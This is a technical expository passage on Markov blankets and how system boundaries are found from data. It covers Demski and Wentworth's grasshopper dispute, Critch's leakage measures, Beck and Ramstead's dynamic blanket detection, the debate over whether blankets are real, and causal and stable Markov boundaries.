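Mogensen's example also shows how common effects mislead these tests. Four processes are linked by 1 → 2 ← 3 → 4, along with some other arrows. The past of process 1 doesn't help predict process 4 if the pasts of 2, 3 and 4 are known. If 3 is left out, process 1 can become informative, because conditioning on the past of 2 connects it to 3, and 3 acts on 4. Suppose process 1 is the outside, 2 is a proposed blanket, and 3 and 4 are the inside. Because process 2 responds to both sides, a test that omits process 3 would indicate that the outside affects process 4 across the blanket.

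Analyses of data recorded over time need assumptions similar to those discussed for snapshots. Mogensen assumes that the data include every relevant process, and faithfulness can fail for processes as it can for variables. The measurements must also be frequent enough. In the original three-variable system, if b were recorded only every second step, the data would include b(t) and b(t−2) but not b(t−1), and x(t) and y(t) would still have a partial correlation of 0.44. A longer record at the same rate would not reduce it.

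Conditioning on the blanket's history is hard in practice. Ten blanket variables recorded for 100 steps give 1,000 values to condition on, and a single long recording contains only one history of each variable. Usable tests therefore assume that the system's rules stay the same over time and that only the recent past matters. Both assumptions are reasonable for many machines but doubtful for an animal that learns.

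Research on these methods continues. *Markov-Equivalent Conditional Independence Graphs on Path Spaces* (2026), for example, studies graphs that represent independences between whole paths.

But a method for testing a proposed partition doesn't determine which partitions to test. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which introduces an algorithm that looks for boundaries in trajectories, notes that the number of blankets in a system grows combinatorially with the number of its components, even when the blankets stay in place. With 20 variables, there are about a trillion ways to assign each variable to one of the four groups.

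## Agents that move: the dispute over fixed variables and an algorithm that tracks boundaries

Counting the ways to divide 20 variables into four groups assumes that each variable stays in its group throughout the recording. This assumption is reasonable if the variables describe organs or machine parts. It fails if they describe places and the agent moves, because the same place can be part of the environment at one moment and part of the agent at the next.

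### A grasshopper in a model made of places

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) argued that this makes Markov blankets unsuitable for marking the edges of agents. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary of his view written as an imaginary conversation, illustrates the argument with a grasshopper.

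Suppose each variable describes the contents of one small region of space at one moment. A grasshopper sits in the middle of a row of three cells and is about to hop left or right, depending on some stimulus. An analyst has to choose which variables go inside the boundary:

| Variables inside the boundary | Problem |
|---|---|
| the middle cell now | leaves out the grasshopper after it hops |
| the middle cell now, the left cell next | right if it hops left; otherwise encloses air and misses the grasshopper |
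| the middle cell now, both outer cells next | always encloses a cell of air |

No fixed set of variables contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else, and the mismatch grows with time. If the grasshopper hops one cell left or right at every step, it could be in any of n + 1 cells after n hops. A set certain to contain it throughout needs (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 variables, of which the grasshopper occupies only n + 1. That is 11 out of 66 after 10 hops and 101 out of 5,151 after 100, so by then about 98% of the variables assigned to the agent describe air.

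The analyst can't avoid this by waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes, because a Markov blanket is a property of a probability distribution over all the possible outcomes. Once the analyst knows every value, nothing is uncertain, so all the variables are trivially independent and any set is a blanket.

An object that moves predictably causes no difficulty, because the analyst can choose the cells along its path in advance. The argument applies only to things that move in response to their surroundings, but that includes almost everything we would call an agent.

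Demski considered solving this problem by giving the grasshopper a variable that describes it wherever it goes, or one variable for each of its neurons. A blanket around those variables would be easy to draw, but building such a model requires having already identified the grasshopper.

### Blankets computed from the state of the world

John Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow because it assumed that a blanket must be a set of nodes in the causal graph. Wentworth's definition allows any random variable, provided that two parts of the world are independent given that variable. The temperature at the surface of an animal's skin qualifies, even though the skin moves, because the state of the world at each moment determines that temperature.

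Suppose the grasshopper lives on a row of 100 cells, each with a smell that varies in strength. Its appetite at the next moment depends on its present appetite and on the smell in the cell it occupies. Two sets of variables screen off its next appetite from the rest of the present world:

- Fixed variables: its present appetite, its position and the smell in each of the 100 cells, which makes 102 variables.
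- Computed variables: its present appetite and the smell wherever it happens to be, which makes two.

The second set is what we would usually call the grasshopper's inner state and sensory input. No single cell carries that input, but it is still a valid random variable.

Wentworth then offered a stronger version of Eisenstat's argument. Knowing which computed variable is the blanket requires knowing where the agent will be, and anyone who knows that has presumably located the agent already. Demski disagreed with this version, pointing out that someone can know that skin temperature, the light falling on the skin and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He marked his post as no longer endorsed and referred readers to Wentworth's comment. According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied by the reply but thought it raised many further questions.

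Demski was right to retract the claim that a moving agent can't have a Markov blanket. Wentworth's stronger version fails as an objection to the definition, but it is still a good objection to searching for a blanket in data. To compute the smell at the grasshopper's position, an analyst needs the position, and a table of cells has no column for it. Searching all the possible computed variables is hopeless because there are too many. Five yes-or-no variables have about 4.3 billion yes-or-no functions, and ten have about 10^308. Many of the functions that pass the independence test are also useless. For example, a variable that copies everything inside the agent makes the inside independent of the outside, since nothing about the inside is left to learn.

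Demski's remaining worry was that a computed variable has no obvious place in a causal graph, which makes it hard to say which of an agent's variables are inputs and which are outputs. For example, an experimenter can make the smell at the grasshopper's position stronger by releasing scent in its cell or by moving the grasshopper to a cell that already smells strongly. The first leaves the grasshopper hidden in the grass, while the second might put it in front of a bird, so "set the smell at the grasshopper to strong" has no definite effect.

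Researchers who study causal abstraction, which relates detailed causal models to simpler ones, deal with this by requiring that two interventions on the detailed system have the same effects in the simple model if they look the same there. Adding the grasshopper's position to the simple model would meet the requirement in this example, but that is again a variable for where the agent is.

### Measuring what leaks across a boundary

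Demski's post was aimed mainly at Andrew Critch, who had proposed a definition of boundaries for use in AI safety. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch divides the state of the world into four parts that correspond to Friston's: the viscera V (internal states), the active boundary A, the passive boundary P (sensory states) and the environment E (external states). Each part is a function of the state of the world, and together they must account for everything without counting anything twice. They needn't be separate regions of space, so the definition can handle the grasshopper. V is its appetite, A is the hop its muscles are producing, and P is the smell at its position. E is its position together with the smells in all the other cells, so hopping counts as an action on the environment.

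Critch doesn't require the separation to be perfect. He measures how far it fails, using conditional mutual information, with a prime marking the next moment:

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is how much the environment reveals about what the system will do next to an observer who already knows the whole system. Exfiltration is how much the viscera reveal about what the environment will do next to an observer who already knows the environment and the boundary. Both are zero for the grasshopper, because the environment affects its appetite only through the smell at its position, and its appetite affects the environment only through its hops.

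To see how the measure behaves, suppose that some feature of the environment is on or off with equal probability. A yes-or-no variable inside the system is normally random, but it sometimes copies that feature directly, without going through the senses:

| How often the inside copies the outside | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| never | 0 bits |
| 10% of the time | 0.007 bits |
| 50% of the time | 0.19 bits |
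| always | 1 bit |

A graded measure suits living things better than an exact condition, since no skin or membrane is perfectly sealed. But how well sealed a boundary appears also depends on how the analyst combines leaks over time. Critch leaves this choice open, mentioning the average and the maximum as possibilities. If a membrane ruptures for one step in a thousand, letting in one bit during that step and nothing otherwise, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits per step, which would make the boundary look almost perfect, while the maximum is 1 bit, which would make it look breached.

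Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that keep its boundary in place. Without something like this, the definition would apply too widely. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has reasonably clear boundaries but isn't sensibly called an agent. Formally, some decision rule that uses only V, A and P must predict the system's next V and A accurately over a long period. This connects decisions to leakage, because no such rule can be perfectly accurate if there is any infiltration. But the requirement would probably not exclude the rock, since the rule "stay as you are" predicts its behaviour very well.

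### Why Critch wanted a definition of boundaries

Critch lists eight problems in AI safety that he thinks a good definition would help with. One is containment, which means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through chosen channels. Another is penalising an AI system for side effects, which requires defining what counts as a change to the environment. A third is corrigibility, the problem of building a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it.

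Critch's underlying idea is that AI systems should respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole. Human preferences vary and are hard to specify, but he argues that preserving a boundary is a special kind of preference. It can be stated in terms such as causation and mutual information, which parties with very different values could check for themselves. He conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries, but he labels this speculation.

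Crossing a boundary doesn't always violate it. Critch describes two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens because of its own decision rule, neither has violated the other. This suggests that the decision rule, besides defining what is alive, could help an outsider distinguish an exchange from an attack.

In this use, misplacing the boundary can do practical harm. If an AI system estimated a person's boundary with a method that misses well-regulated quantities, such as body temperature, it could treat interference with those quantities as a change to the environment rather than to the person.

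Critch doesn't offer a way to find the four parts. His variables describe the world completely, so knowing its present state is enough to predict its future as well as possible. Real recordings are incomplete, so a division with no leakage in the full system can appear to leak, as happened when a blanket's earlier values were missing.

The measures also depend on which histories the analyst considers. Suppose a simulation contains one moving pattern on an otherwise empty grid, and the analyst knows the starting state. The environment then contains no information that the analyst lacks, so infiltration and exfiltration are zero for every possible division. The measures can show that the pattern holds together better than an arbitrary set of cells only if the histories include collisions, food or anything else that might disturb it. Someone has to choose these histories or produce them by experiment.

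### Labels that change over time

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead propose a way to find moving boundaries. They think earlier work on the free-energy principle was too strict because it required a blanket to consist of the same elements at all times, so a flame travelling along a fuse could not count as a thing. They also think it was too permissive, because any segment of the unburned fuse would count as one.

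Their solution is to allow moving boundaries and choose among them by parsimony. They look for the division of the system that allows the simplest accurate description of how the whole system behaves.

The model has two levels. At the lower level are the measured elements, such as the locations along a fuse, each with several measurements at every moment. At the upper level are three small groups of numbers that nobody measures, which summarise the environment (s), the boundary (b) and the object's interior (z). For a single object, Beck and Ramstead assume the following:

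1. Each element has a label at each moment, which is environment, boundary or object.
2. An element's measurements are a linear function of the summary that its label names, plus noise. An element labelled "boundary", for example, reflects b and neither of the others.
3. The next values of s, b and z are linear functions of their present values, plus noise. The environment and the interior have no direct influence on each other.
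4. An element's label can change, but it can't go from environment to object, or back, without first being boundary.

Each label can also have several "roles", each with its own formula for the measurements. The environment of a flame needs at least two, because the burned and unburned parts of the fuse look different. When there are several objects, each has its own boundary and interior, and all of them share one environment.

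To fit this model, the algorithm has to estimate the labels, the summaries and the formulas, none of which it knows at the start. It uses a standard method called variational Bayesian expectation maximisation:

1. Given the current estimate of the summaries, work out how probable each label is for every element at every moment.
2. Given those probabilities, re-estimate the summaries over the whole recording, using the measurements both before and after each moment.
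3. Alternate between these two steps, then update the formulas to suit the new estimates.
4. Repeat from the beginning.

Beck and Ramstead run the algorithm at least ten times on each problem, and each run goes through the data 50 times. They keep the run with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that rises when the model fits the data better and falls when the model is more complex. This avoids examining every possible division.

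This answers Eisenstat's argument in practice as well as in principle. The variables still describe places, but the boundary is whichever places have the boundary label at the time, so it is a computed variable in Wentworth's sense. The analyst doesn't need to know beforehand where the object is.

However, unlike grow-shrink and total conditioning, the algorithm never tests for independence. The model assumes the separation between s and z, so every solution in which all three labels appear contains a boundary between an inside and an outside. Finding such a boundary is therefore not evidence that the system has a blanket. The evidence has to come from comparing the model's fit with that of models without this separation.

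The built-in separation is also weaker than Beck and Ramstead suggest. They state that b is a trajectory blanket, but their model allows a single component of b to respond to both sides, as skin temperature does. In that case, b isn't necessarily a trajectory blanket.

### What the four test systems showed

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulated systems.

**Newton's cradle.** Five balls hang in a row, and when the ball at one end strikes the others, the ball at the far end swings out. Beck and Ramstead first applied an older method that assigns each ball a fixed label based on the forces between them. It always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm gave different answers on different runs, and two were especially common:

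| Solution | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | the swinging balls, on either side | balls at the moment of collision | the stationary balls |
| Second most common | the balls swinging on one side | the stationary balls | the balls swinging on the other side |

Beck and Ramstead regard both solutions as sensible, because people see the cradle either as one pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. In the first solution, the object jumps from one end of the row to the other, so the motion persists rather than any particular ball. Most of the time, no ball has the boundary label, although the model still tracks b. The duplicated sensors also allowed several answers for one system, but here the answers differ on what the object is.

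In a simulation of a burning fuse, a flame moved along a line of fuel particles, and the data were the fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 locations. Beck and Ramstead varied the fuel and oxygen so that some flames burned steadily, others fluctuated and some went out. In the best-scoring solution, the object was the flame, the boundary was its front and back edges, and the environment was the rest of the fuse. When one flame went out, the object disappeared.

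The algorithm sometimes converged on a worse, lower-scoring solution in which the object was the burned section behind the flame. Beck and Ramstead also noticed that z mainly tracked the heat being released, while s, the summary of the environment, best reflected the flame's position. This division is sensible and matches the grasshopper example, where position belonged to the environment.

In the Lorenz system example, the algorithm received only one element, a point whose three coordinates follow the chaotic Lorenz equations. The point circles one region for a while and then switches to another. The algorithm labelled it "object" near one region, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. With only one element, nothing is inside or outside anything else, so these labels mark phases in time. Beck and Ramstead suggest interpreting the result as an object that changes identity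 when it crosses between phases.

In Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation, particles attract and repel one another according to their distance. The version Beck and Ramstead used starts as a disordered soup and forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating arms. They allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the disordered soup, the simple membrane, the membrane with arms, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane changed shape, the algorithm therefore treated it as a new object. It also kept changing the labels of eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane.

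Someone looking for agents would probably have wanted the algorithm to return one cell, bounded by its membrane. It returned something closer to a list of parts and stages. This result may be useful for describing the simulation, but it shows that a parsimonious division needn't be a division into agents.

Beck and Ramstead don't report an accuracy score against a known boundary for any of the four systems. The fuse comes closest to a real check, because the simulation determines where the fuel is burning, and the object the algorithm finds can be compared with that region by eye. The results for the cradle were judged against human intuition, and those for the cell against structures that people can see. The Lorenz system had no independently known answer. A stricter test would generate data from a system with known labels and count how many the algorithm recovers.

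Beck and Ramstead also warn against using the fitted model for prediction. It treats every nonlinear effect as noise, and its labels don't depend on what the boundary is doing. Without new measurements, its estimate of where the object is soon becomes unreliable. Suppose an environment element has a 5% chance of becoming boundary at each step, and a boundary element has a 5% chance of going each way. The probability that an element labelled "environment" still has that label falls to 52% after 20 unobserved steps and 37% after 50. A random guess among the three labels would be right 33% of the time.

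### Unrecorded causes, copies and regulators

The four tests include no unrecorded cause, duplicated sensor or effective regulator, and Beck and Ramstead report no experiments with any of these. The model's structure indicates what would probably happen in each case.

Suppose that nobody records b in the system where b drives both x and y. The correct description has x inside, y outside and an unrecorded boundary between them. The model can represent this, since a boundary summary can exist without any elements, as it did for most of the time in the cradle. But a simpler description reproduces the behaviour of x and y exactly. It uses a single summary that tracks the past values of b, with x and y as two noisy readings of it. Parsimony favours this description, so the algorithm should give x and y the same label. For example, it would treat two crows that react to the same unrecorded alarm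 call as one object.

Duplicated sensors cause this algorithm less trouble than they cause total conditioning, which discards both the sensor and its copy. The algorithm describes both as readings of the same summary, so neither makes the other redundant. It would give them the same label, so if the fire alarm's sensor is in its boundary, the lobby panel that copies it would be too. Copies can also distort how the algorithm divides everything else. The score adds up the fit for every element, so a quantity recorded 100 times counts 100 times, and describing it well raises the score more. Adding displays to the lobby could therefore change where the best boundary lies.

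The algorithm is likely to fail on Kennaway's controller when the measurements are far apart. The heating and the weather have a correlation of −0.999, so one summary that drives them in opposite directions accounts for 99.8% of the heating's variance. The simplest description therefore puts them in the same group, although the heating is the controller's output and the weather is the disturbance it opposes. The room temperature barely varies, so its label would have little effect on the score.

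The controller responds in a hundredth of a second. Measurements taken closer together than that would help, because they would show that the room's temperature predicts how the heating changes next. The model's linear rules can represent that relation, but whether the algorithm would use it depends on how noisy the measurements are, because the temperature fluctuates only about a twenty-third as much as the weather.

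All three cases have the same cause. The algorithm groups elements that a single summary can describe, which works for a flame or a set of balls that swing together. But things that vary together needn't belong to the same agent, and a good regulator varies together with the disturbances it opposes.

### Does the boundary belong to the model or to the world?

Even a perfect score on these tests would not answer Bruineberg and colleagues' objection to the whole project. They argue that a Markov blanket exists only relative to a model, so its location depends partly on the modeller's choices. In their view, nobody can simply detect blankets and use them to settle where a system ends.

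Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer (H) activates neurons in the patient's spine (S), which make the leg kick (M). The patient's brain can also send a command (C) to the same neurons, and somebody else could move the leg by kicking it (K). The arrows run

H → S ← C and S → M ← K.

If C is the internal state, its boundary contains its child S and its co-parent H. If S is the internal state, its boundary contains H, C, M and K. The boundary therefore includes the doctor's hammer in both cases, and a stranger's kick in the second. The reflex example resembles that of the animal whose boundary included the wind, but Bruineberg and colleagues also use it to question the labels. Friston's scheme requires every member of a boundary to be a sensory or an active state, and neither label suits the hammer. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that papers on the free-energy principle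 treat co-parents inconsistently or don't mention them.

A defender could say that the graph is too coarse, since the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. Adding these steps would remove the hammer from the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that one can keep adding causes closer to the neurons, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse, with no natural place to stop, so the modeller's choice of detail determines which cause counts as the sensory surface.

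They find similar choices in Friston's 2013 simulation, in which particles in a fluid form a blob with what looks like a membrane. Friston recorded which particles had electrochemical effects on which others. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states, and their parents, children and co-parents as the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues object that he gave no reason for ignoring the ordinary mechanical forces between the particles. They also think the membrane is unsurprising, because the forces act only over short distances, so the particles that affect the chosen eight must be nearby.

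Beck and Ramstead present their results as settling part of this debate, and they do show that blankets needn't be fixed or tied to particular matter. But they largely agree with the critics about realism. They write that a blanket indicates only a possible way of dividing a system, and that their labels have no special metaphysical significance. A label is good if it makes the data easier to predict and compress. Bruineberg and colleagues had already described parsimony as the usual way of choosing between models and pointed out that the choice depends on the data. For example, brain scans that average over thousands of neurons can't support a model of single neurons.

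Their article appeared with more than 30 commentaries. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning against using a modelling tool to draw conclusions about what exists, but they think a sharp distinction overlooks a continuum of interpretations between the two extremes. Their reply is reasonable, because a boundary can depend on a model without being arbitrary. One way to place a boundary on the continuum is to test how far it stays the same when the variables, the level of detail and the method change. The edges of the flame do fairly well, since the best-scoring solution agrees with where the fuel is burning. The boundary in Newton's cradle does badly, because it changes between runs on the same data.

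*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) goes further, arguing that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so a stable blanket can't be a feature of an organism or of any model that captures what keeps it alive. Moving labels answer part of this objection, because they let matter pass through the boundary while the object persists. But the formulas that describe each object stay the same for the whole recording, so an organism that reorganises itself would become a different object, as the simulated membrane did when it grew arms. Clark's caterpillar, however, is supposed to be the same animal as the butterfly.

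*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) agrees that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder", but argues that its location matters to the beholder. To work out what its own actions have caused, a thinking creature needs a model of the world that includes its own boundary. The knee-jerk patient, for instance, has to distinguish a kick they decided on from one the hammer caused. If they drew the boundary in the wrong place, they would make wrong predictions about what happens when they decide to kick.

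## What experiments can recover

Someone deciding whether to act wants to know what the action will do, but passive data often can't show this. For example, they didn't show whether exposure to the virus (A) leads to influenza (T) or the other way round. Researchers can find out with an experiment that keeps a random half of a group at home. If fewer people in that half catch influenza than in the other, the arrow runs from A to T.

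Setting a variable also changes the boundaries around it, because it removes the arrows that point into that variable. Suppose doctors hold each patient's fever (C) at a randomly chosen level. Neither infection then affects the fever, so T's boundary shrinks from {A, B, C} to {A}. The bacterial infection (B) drops out too, since it was useful only for interpreting the fever.

### Boundaries for choosing a treatment

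Triantafillou, Jabbari and Cooper (2021), in *Causal Markov Boundaries*, distinguish three kinds of boundary. Their setting is a doctor who has to choose a treatment X, wants to predict an outcome Y, and knows some of the patient's characteristics from before the treatment:

- The observational Markov boundary of Y is its ordinary Markov boundary in passive data, such as hospital records.
- The interventional Markov boundary of Y relative to X is its Markov boundary in data from an experiment that sets X.
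- A causal Markov boundary is a set that is as informative as possible while still allowing passive data to give the right answer about setting X.

The last definition needs some notation. P(Y | do(X), W) is the distribution of Y among patients with characteristics W when an experimenter sets X. X and W together form a causal Markov boundary if:

1. The causal graph and passive data are enough to work out P(Y | do(X), W).
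2. Adding any other characteristics to W either leaves the prediction unchanged or makes it impossible to work out from passive data.
3. No smaller part of W gives the same prediction.

The following graph has the same boundaries as their main example. The treatment X affects Y directly, and a row of hidden variables also links them:

X ← L1 → A ← L2 → B ← L3 → Y, with X → Y.

Suppose every effect and every variance equals 1. The true effect of X on Y is then 1, and a calculation for each choice of characteristics gives:

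| Characteristics used | Effect of X estimated from passive data | Variance of Y left unexplained in an experiment on X |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1.67 |
| A and B | 1.08 | 1.63 |

A and B are both colliders. Conditioning on both opens the path through the hidden variables, so estimates from observational data overstate the effect of X by 8%. The causal Markov boundary is therefore {X, B}, while the observational and interventional boundaries are both {X, A, B}. A doctor with experimental data should use both A and B, but a doctor with only hospital records should ignore A, even though it is in the observational boundary.

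A target can have several causal Markov boundaries, or none. It has none if an unrecorded variable directly affects both the treatment and the outcome, as when doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look frail and the data don't record frailty. Triantafillou and colleagues prove, assuming faithfulness in the experimental distribution, that every causal boundary is a subset of the observational boundary. They also prove that if the interventional boundary is a causal boundary, it equals the observational boundary.

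### Combining large records with a small trial

Hospitals often have records of many thousands of patients and a trial with a few hundred. The trial is free of hidden causes of the treatment but too small to show how the effect varies between kinds of patient. Triantafillou and colleagues combine the two with a Bayesian method called FindIMB:

1. Estimate the observational boundary of Y from the records.
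2. For each subset of that boundary, consider the hypothesis that it is the interventional boundary but the records give misleading predictions about setting X. For the whole boundary, also consider the hypothesis that the records are reliable.
3. Calculate how probable the trial results are under each hypothesis. If the records are reliable, they predict the trial closely. If they are misleading, the method starts with no expectation about the trial.
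4. Average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

To see how step 3 works, suppose that 70% of treated patients in 10,000 records recovered, that the trial treats 20 patients, and that the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand:

| Recoveries in the trial | Probability if the records are reliable | Probability if they are misleading | Updated probability that they are reliable | Combined estimate of the recovery rate |
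|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.19 | 0.048 | 80% | 70% |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 7.5% | 43% |

In the first row, 20 patients are enough to justify using all 10,000 records. In the second, the method relies mostly on the trial rather than the records.

Triantafillou and colleagues tested FindIMB on random causal graphs in which a third of the variables were latent. They combined 10,000 passive samples with 100, 200 or 1,000 experimental ones. With 10 recorded variables, FindIMB's predictions were more accurate than those made from the passive data alone, from the experimental data alone, or by a method that first reconstructs the whole graph from both. With 40, they were at least as accurate as those made from either kind of data alone.

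Passive data alone also did better than experimental data alone in all of these tests, and often nearly as well as the two combined. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that in random graphs the bias from colliders is often negligible, and that some recorded variables usually serve as proxies for the hidden ones. This explanation has the same weakness as the measure-zero defence of faithfulness, since patients and agents are not random graphs. The researchers also built a system in which a recorded variable is a collider between a hidden cause of the treatment and a hidden cause of the outcome. As they strengthened its links, predictions from the passive data became increasingly biased, while FindIMB detected the problem and relied on the experimental data.

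The method helps to choose an action, but it would not find an agent's boundary. All the characteristics must predate the treatment, so the data never contain the outcome's effects, which would include an agent's effectors.

### Stable blankets

When nobody can randomise anything, the data may still come from several environments, such as mice on different diets. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, treat each environment as an unplanned experiment that changes some variables, and assume that these changes never act directly on the target Y. Many predictors of Y then become unreliable, because the relation between Y and one of its effects shifts when something else starts to act on that effect.

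The stable blanket of Y leaves out such predictors:

1. Find the children of Y on which the changes act directly.
2. Set aside those children and all of their descendants.
3. Among the remaining variables, take the smallest set that makes Y independent of the others.

It always contains Y's parents, and also any children that survive step 2 and those children's other parents.

Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, gives an example with six predictors. The Markov boundary contains all six, and the stable blanket is {X1, X2, X5, X6}. The following graph produces those two sets if the environments change X1 and X3:

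| Predictors | Relation to Y | In the stable blanket? |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | parents | yes |
| X3 | child that the environments change | no |
| X4 | other parent of X3 | no |
| X5 | child that the environments leave alone | yes |
| X6 | other parent of X5 | yes |

X4 drops out because it is useful only for interpreting X3. X1 stays even though the environments change it, because Y responds to X1 the same way wherever X1's value comes from.

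In a small model from Pfister and colleagues, using an unstable predictor leads to errors in new environments. The model is Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + I + noise, where each noise term has variance 1 and I is a constant that differs between environments. An ordinary regression on both predictors gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + V), where V is the variance of I across the environments in the data. If V is 1, the weight is 1/3, and in a new environment where I is 10, the predictions are too high by 3.3 on average. A regression on X1 alone makes errors with a standard deviation of 1 in every environment. The weight on X2 shrinks towards zero as V grows, so data from a few very different environments can reduce this error more than a large amount of data from similar ones.

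If nothing is changed, the stable blanket is the whole Markov boundary. If the changes act on every variable except Y, it contains only Y's parents. This could help to separate an agent's sensors from its effectors. In the example of the animal deciding whether to push a door, the decision's Markov boundary consisted of what the animal saw, the door's position and the wind. If people sometimes move the door, the stable blanket contains only what the animal sees. It excludes the door, which the animal acts on, and the wind, which was never part of the animal.

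Pfister and colleagues estimate a stable blanket without knowing the graph. They fit a regression to each subset of the predictors, score it for accuracy and for how little it varies between environments, and average the models that pass both tests. They applied this to the levels of 3,939 proteins in the livers of mice on low-fat and high-fat diets, with 315 measurements. The target was Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol, and many of the genes the method selected most often belonged to the same pathway or an adjacent one. The method also separated genes whose relation to Hmgcs1 held across diets from those whose relation changed. The agreement with known pathways is encouraging, but it can't show whether the unfamiliar genes on the list belong there.

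Recovering the stable blanket from data still requires faithfulness. It also requires every relevant change to shift the average of Y given the predictors, so a change that affects only the spread of Y would be missed.

### Hidden variables and loops

Pfister and colleagues assume that the graph has no hidden variables or loops. Xiang extends the stable blanket to graphs that can have them, but has to restrict which variables the changes may act on.

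With hidden variables, the changes must not act on the target's district, which is the set of variables linked to it by hidden common causes. A small case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that gene A influences gene T, that a hidden regulator L drives both, and that the environment adds an amount I to A's activity:

A = L + I + noise and T = A + L + noise.

No set of recorded variables gives a stable prediction of T. If an analyst leaves A out, T shifts whenever I changes, because A passes the change on. Including A doesn't solve the problem. If every variance is 1 and I is 0, the best prediction of T is 1.5 × A, because a high value of A suggests a high value of L. If I is 10, the same value of A suggests a much lower value of L, so the prediction is too high by 5.

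Completely randomising A would remove L's influence on it, so the analyst could measure the effect of A on T directly. But many real interventions, such as diets and drugs, only push a variable up or down and leave its other causes in place.

Hidden variables can also bring back the problem of several boundaries. In one of Xiang's examples, the changes reach the target Y through a row of variables linked by hidden causes:

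I1 → X2 ↔ X3 ↔ X4 ← Y.

An analyst can keep the prediction of Y stable by discarding either X2 or X4, along with its descendants, because either choice leaves a collider that blocks the path. Discarding X2 leads to the set {X1, X3, X4, X5, X8}, and discarding X4 leads to {X1, X5, X6, X7}. Xiang calls such sets stable frontiers, proves conditions under which there is only one, and reserves the name "stable blanket" for that case. If there are several, Xiang suggests discarding the variables furthest from the target, since this tends to keep more information.

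Xiang treats variables that influence one another in a loop as a single unit, called a strongly connected component. The boundary of Y consists of the other variables in its component, the components of its children, and the parents of all these. The changes must not act on Y's own component.

This condition is a serious obstacle for agents. The influences in Friston's partition run in a loop through all four groups, so the groups form one component. The boundary of an internal variable then includes everything in the loop, and the theory permits no changes to any of it. A researcher could avoid the loop by treating each variable at each moment as a separate variable, but the unrecorded past would then become a hidden cause, as in the out-of-equilibrium systems.

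### Which experiment fits which failure

Stable blankets make use of whatever changes happen to occur. A researcher who can choose the changes can do better, but the right choice depends on why the passive estimate failed:

| Failure | Experiment that can mislead | Experiment that resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden regulator | setting only one of the two genes | setting each gene in turn |
| Parity rule | randomising the switches and testing them one at a time | flipping one switch while holding the others fixed |
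| Duplicated sensor | changing the smoke | changing the panel without the sensor |
| Feedback controller | disturbing the room and watching only its temperature | disturbing the room with the heating free to respond, and again with it fixed |
| Selected cells | knocking out a gene before the cells grow and comparing percentages | comparing the numbers of cells, or knocking out the gene after growth |
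| Out-of-equilibrium blanket | recording the blanket's present state | holding the blanket constant |

The hidden regulator is the simplest case. In the graph T ← L → A ← B, genes T and A had a correlation of 0.41 when all the effects and variances were 1. If experimenters set A at random, the correlation disappears and B drops out of T's boundary. This shows that A doesn't influence T, but the result would be the same if T influenced A, so they have to set T as well. If A doesn't respond to T either, then a hidden common cause or selection must have produced the original correlation. A finite experiment can't prove that an effect is exactly zero, but with 1,000 cells an observed correlation of zero rules out true values beyond about ±0.06.

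Randomising a variable can fail to reveal its effect when the system follows a parity rule. Suppose experimenters randomise only one of the three switches. The light is on half the time in both positions, so the average effect is zero. Randomising all three with a fair coin doesn't help if they still test one switch at a time, because it reproduces the distribution in which that test failed. If they hold two switches fixed and flip the third, the light goes from being on 10% of the time to 90%, or the reverse, and about a dozen trials are enough to show it. They can also hold any other variables fixed so that the trials are comparable.

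If holding the switches fixed is impractical, experimenters can set each one with a biased coin, because the switches are individually uncorrelated with the light only when the coin is fair. When each switch is up 90% of the time, its correlation with the light is 0.34, and a test of one switch at a time needs only about 70 observations.

Experiments can separate duplicated sensors only if someone can set each one alone. For example, an experimenter could change the lobby panel and see that the alarm stays silent. Adding smoke can't separate the sensor from the panel because it changes both together. With ten sensors and ten copies, the experimenter could vary all ten panel readings at once. If the alarm never responded to any combination, this one series of trials would eliminate 1,023 of the 1,024 possible boundaries.

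No such experiment exists when one quantity is defined as a function of another. Nobody can change a person's body mass index while holding their weight and height fixed, or change adjusted income without changing income. In these cases the researcher has to choose which description to use, because there is no fact about mechanisms for an experiment to find.

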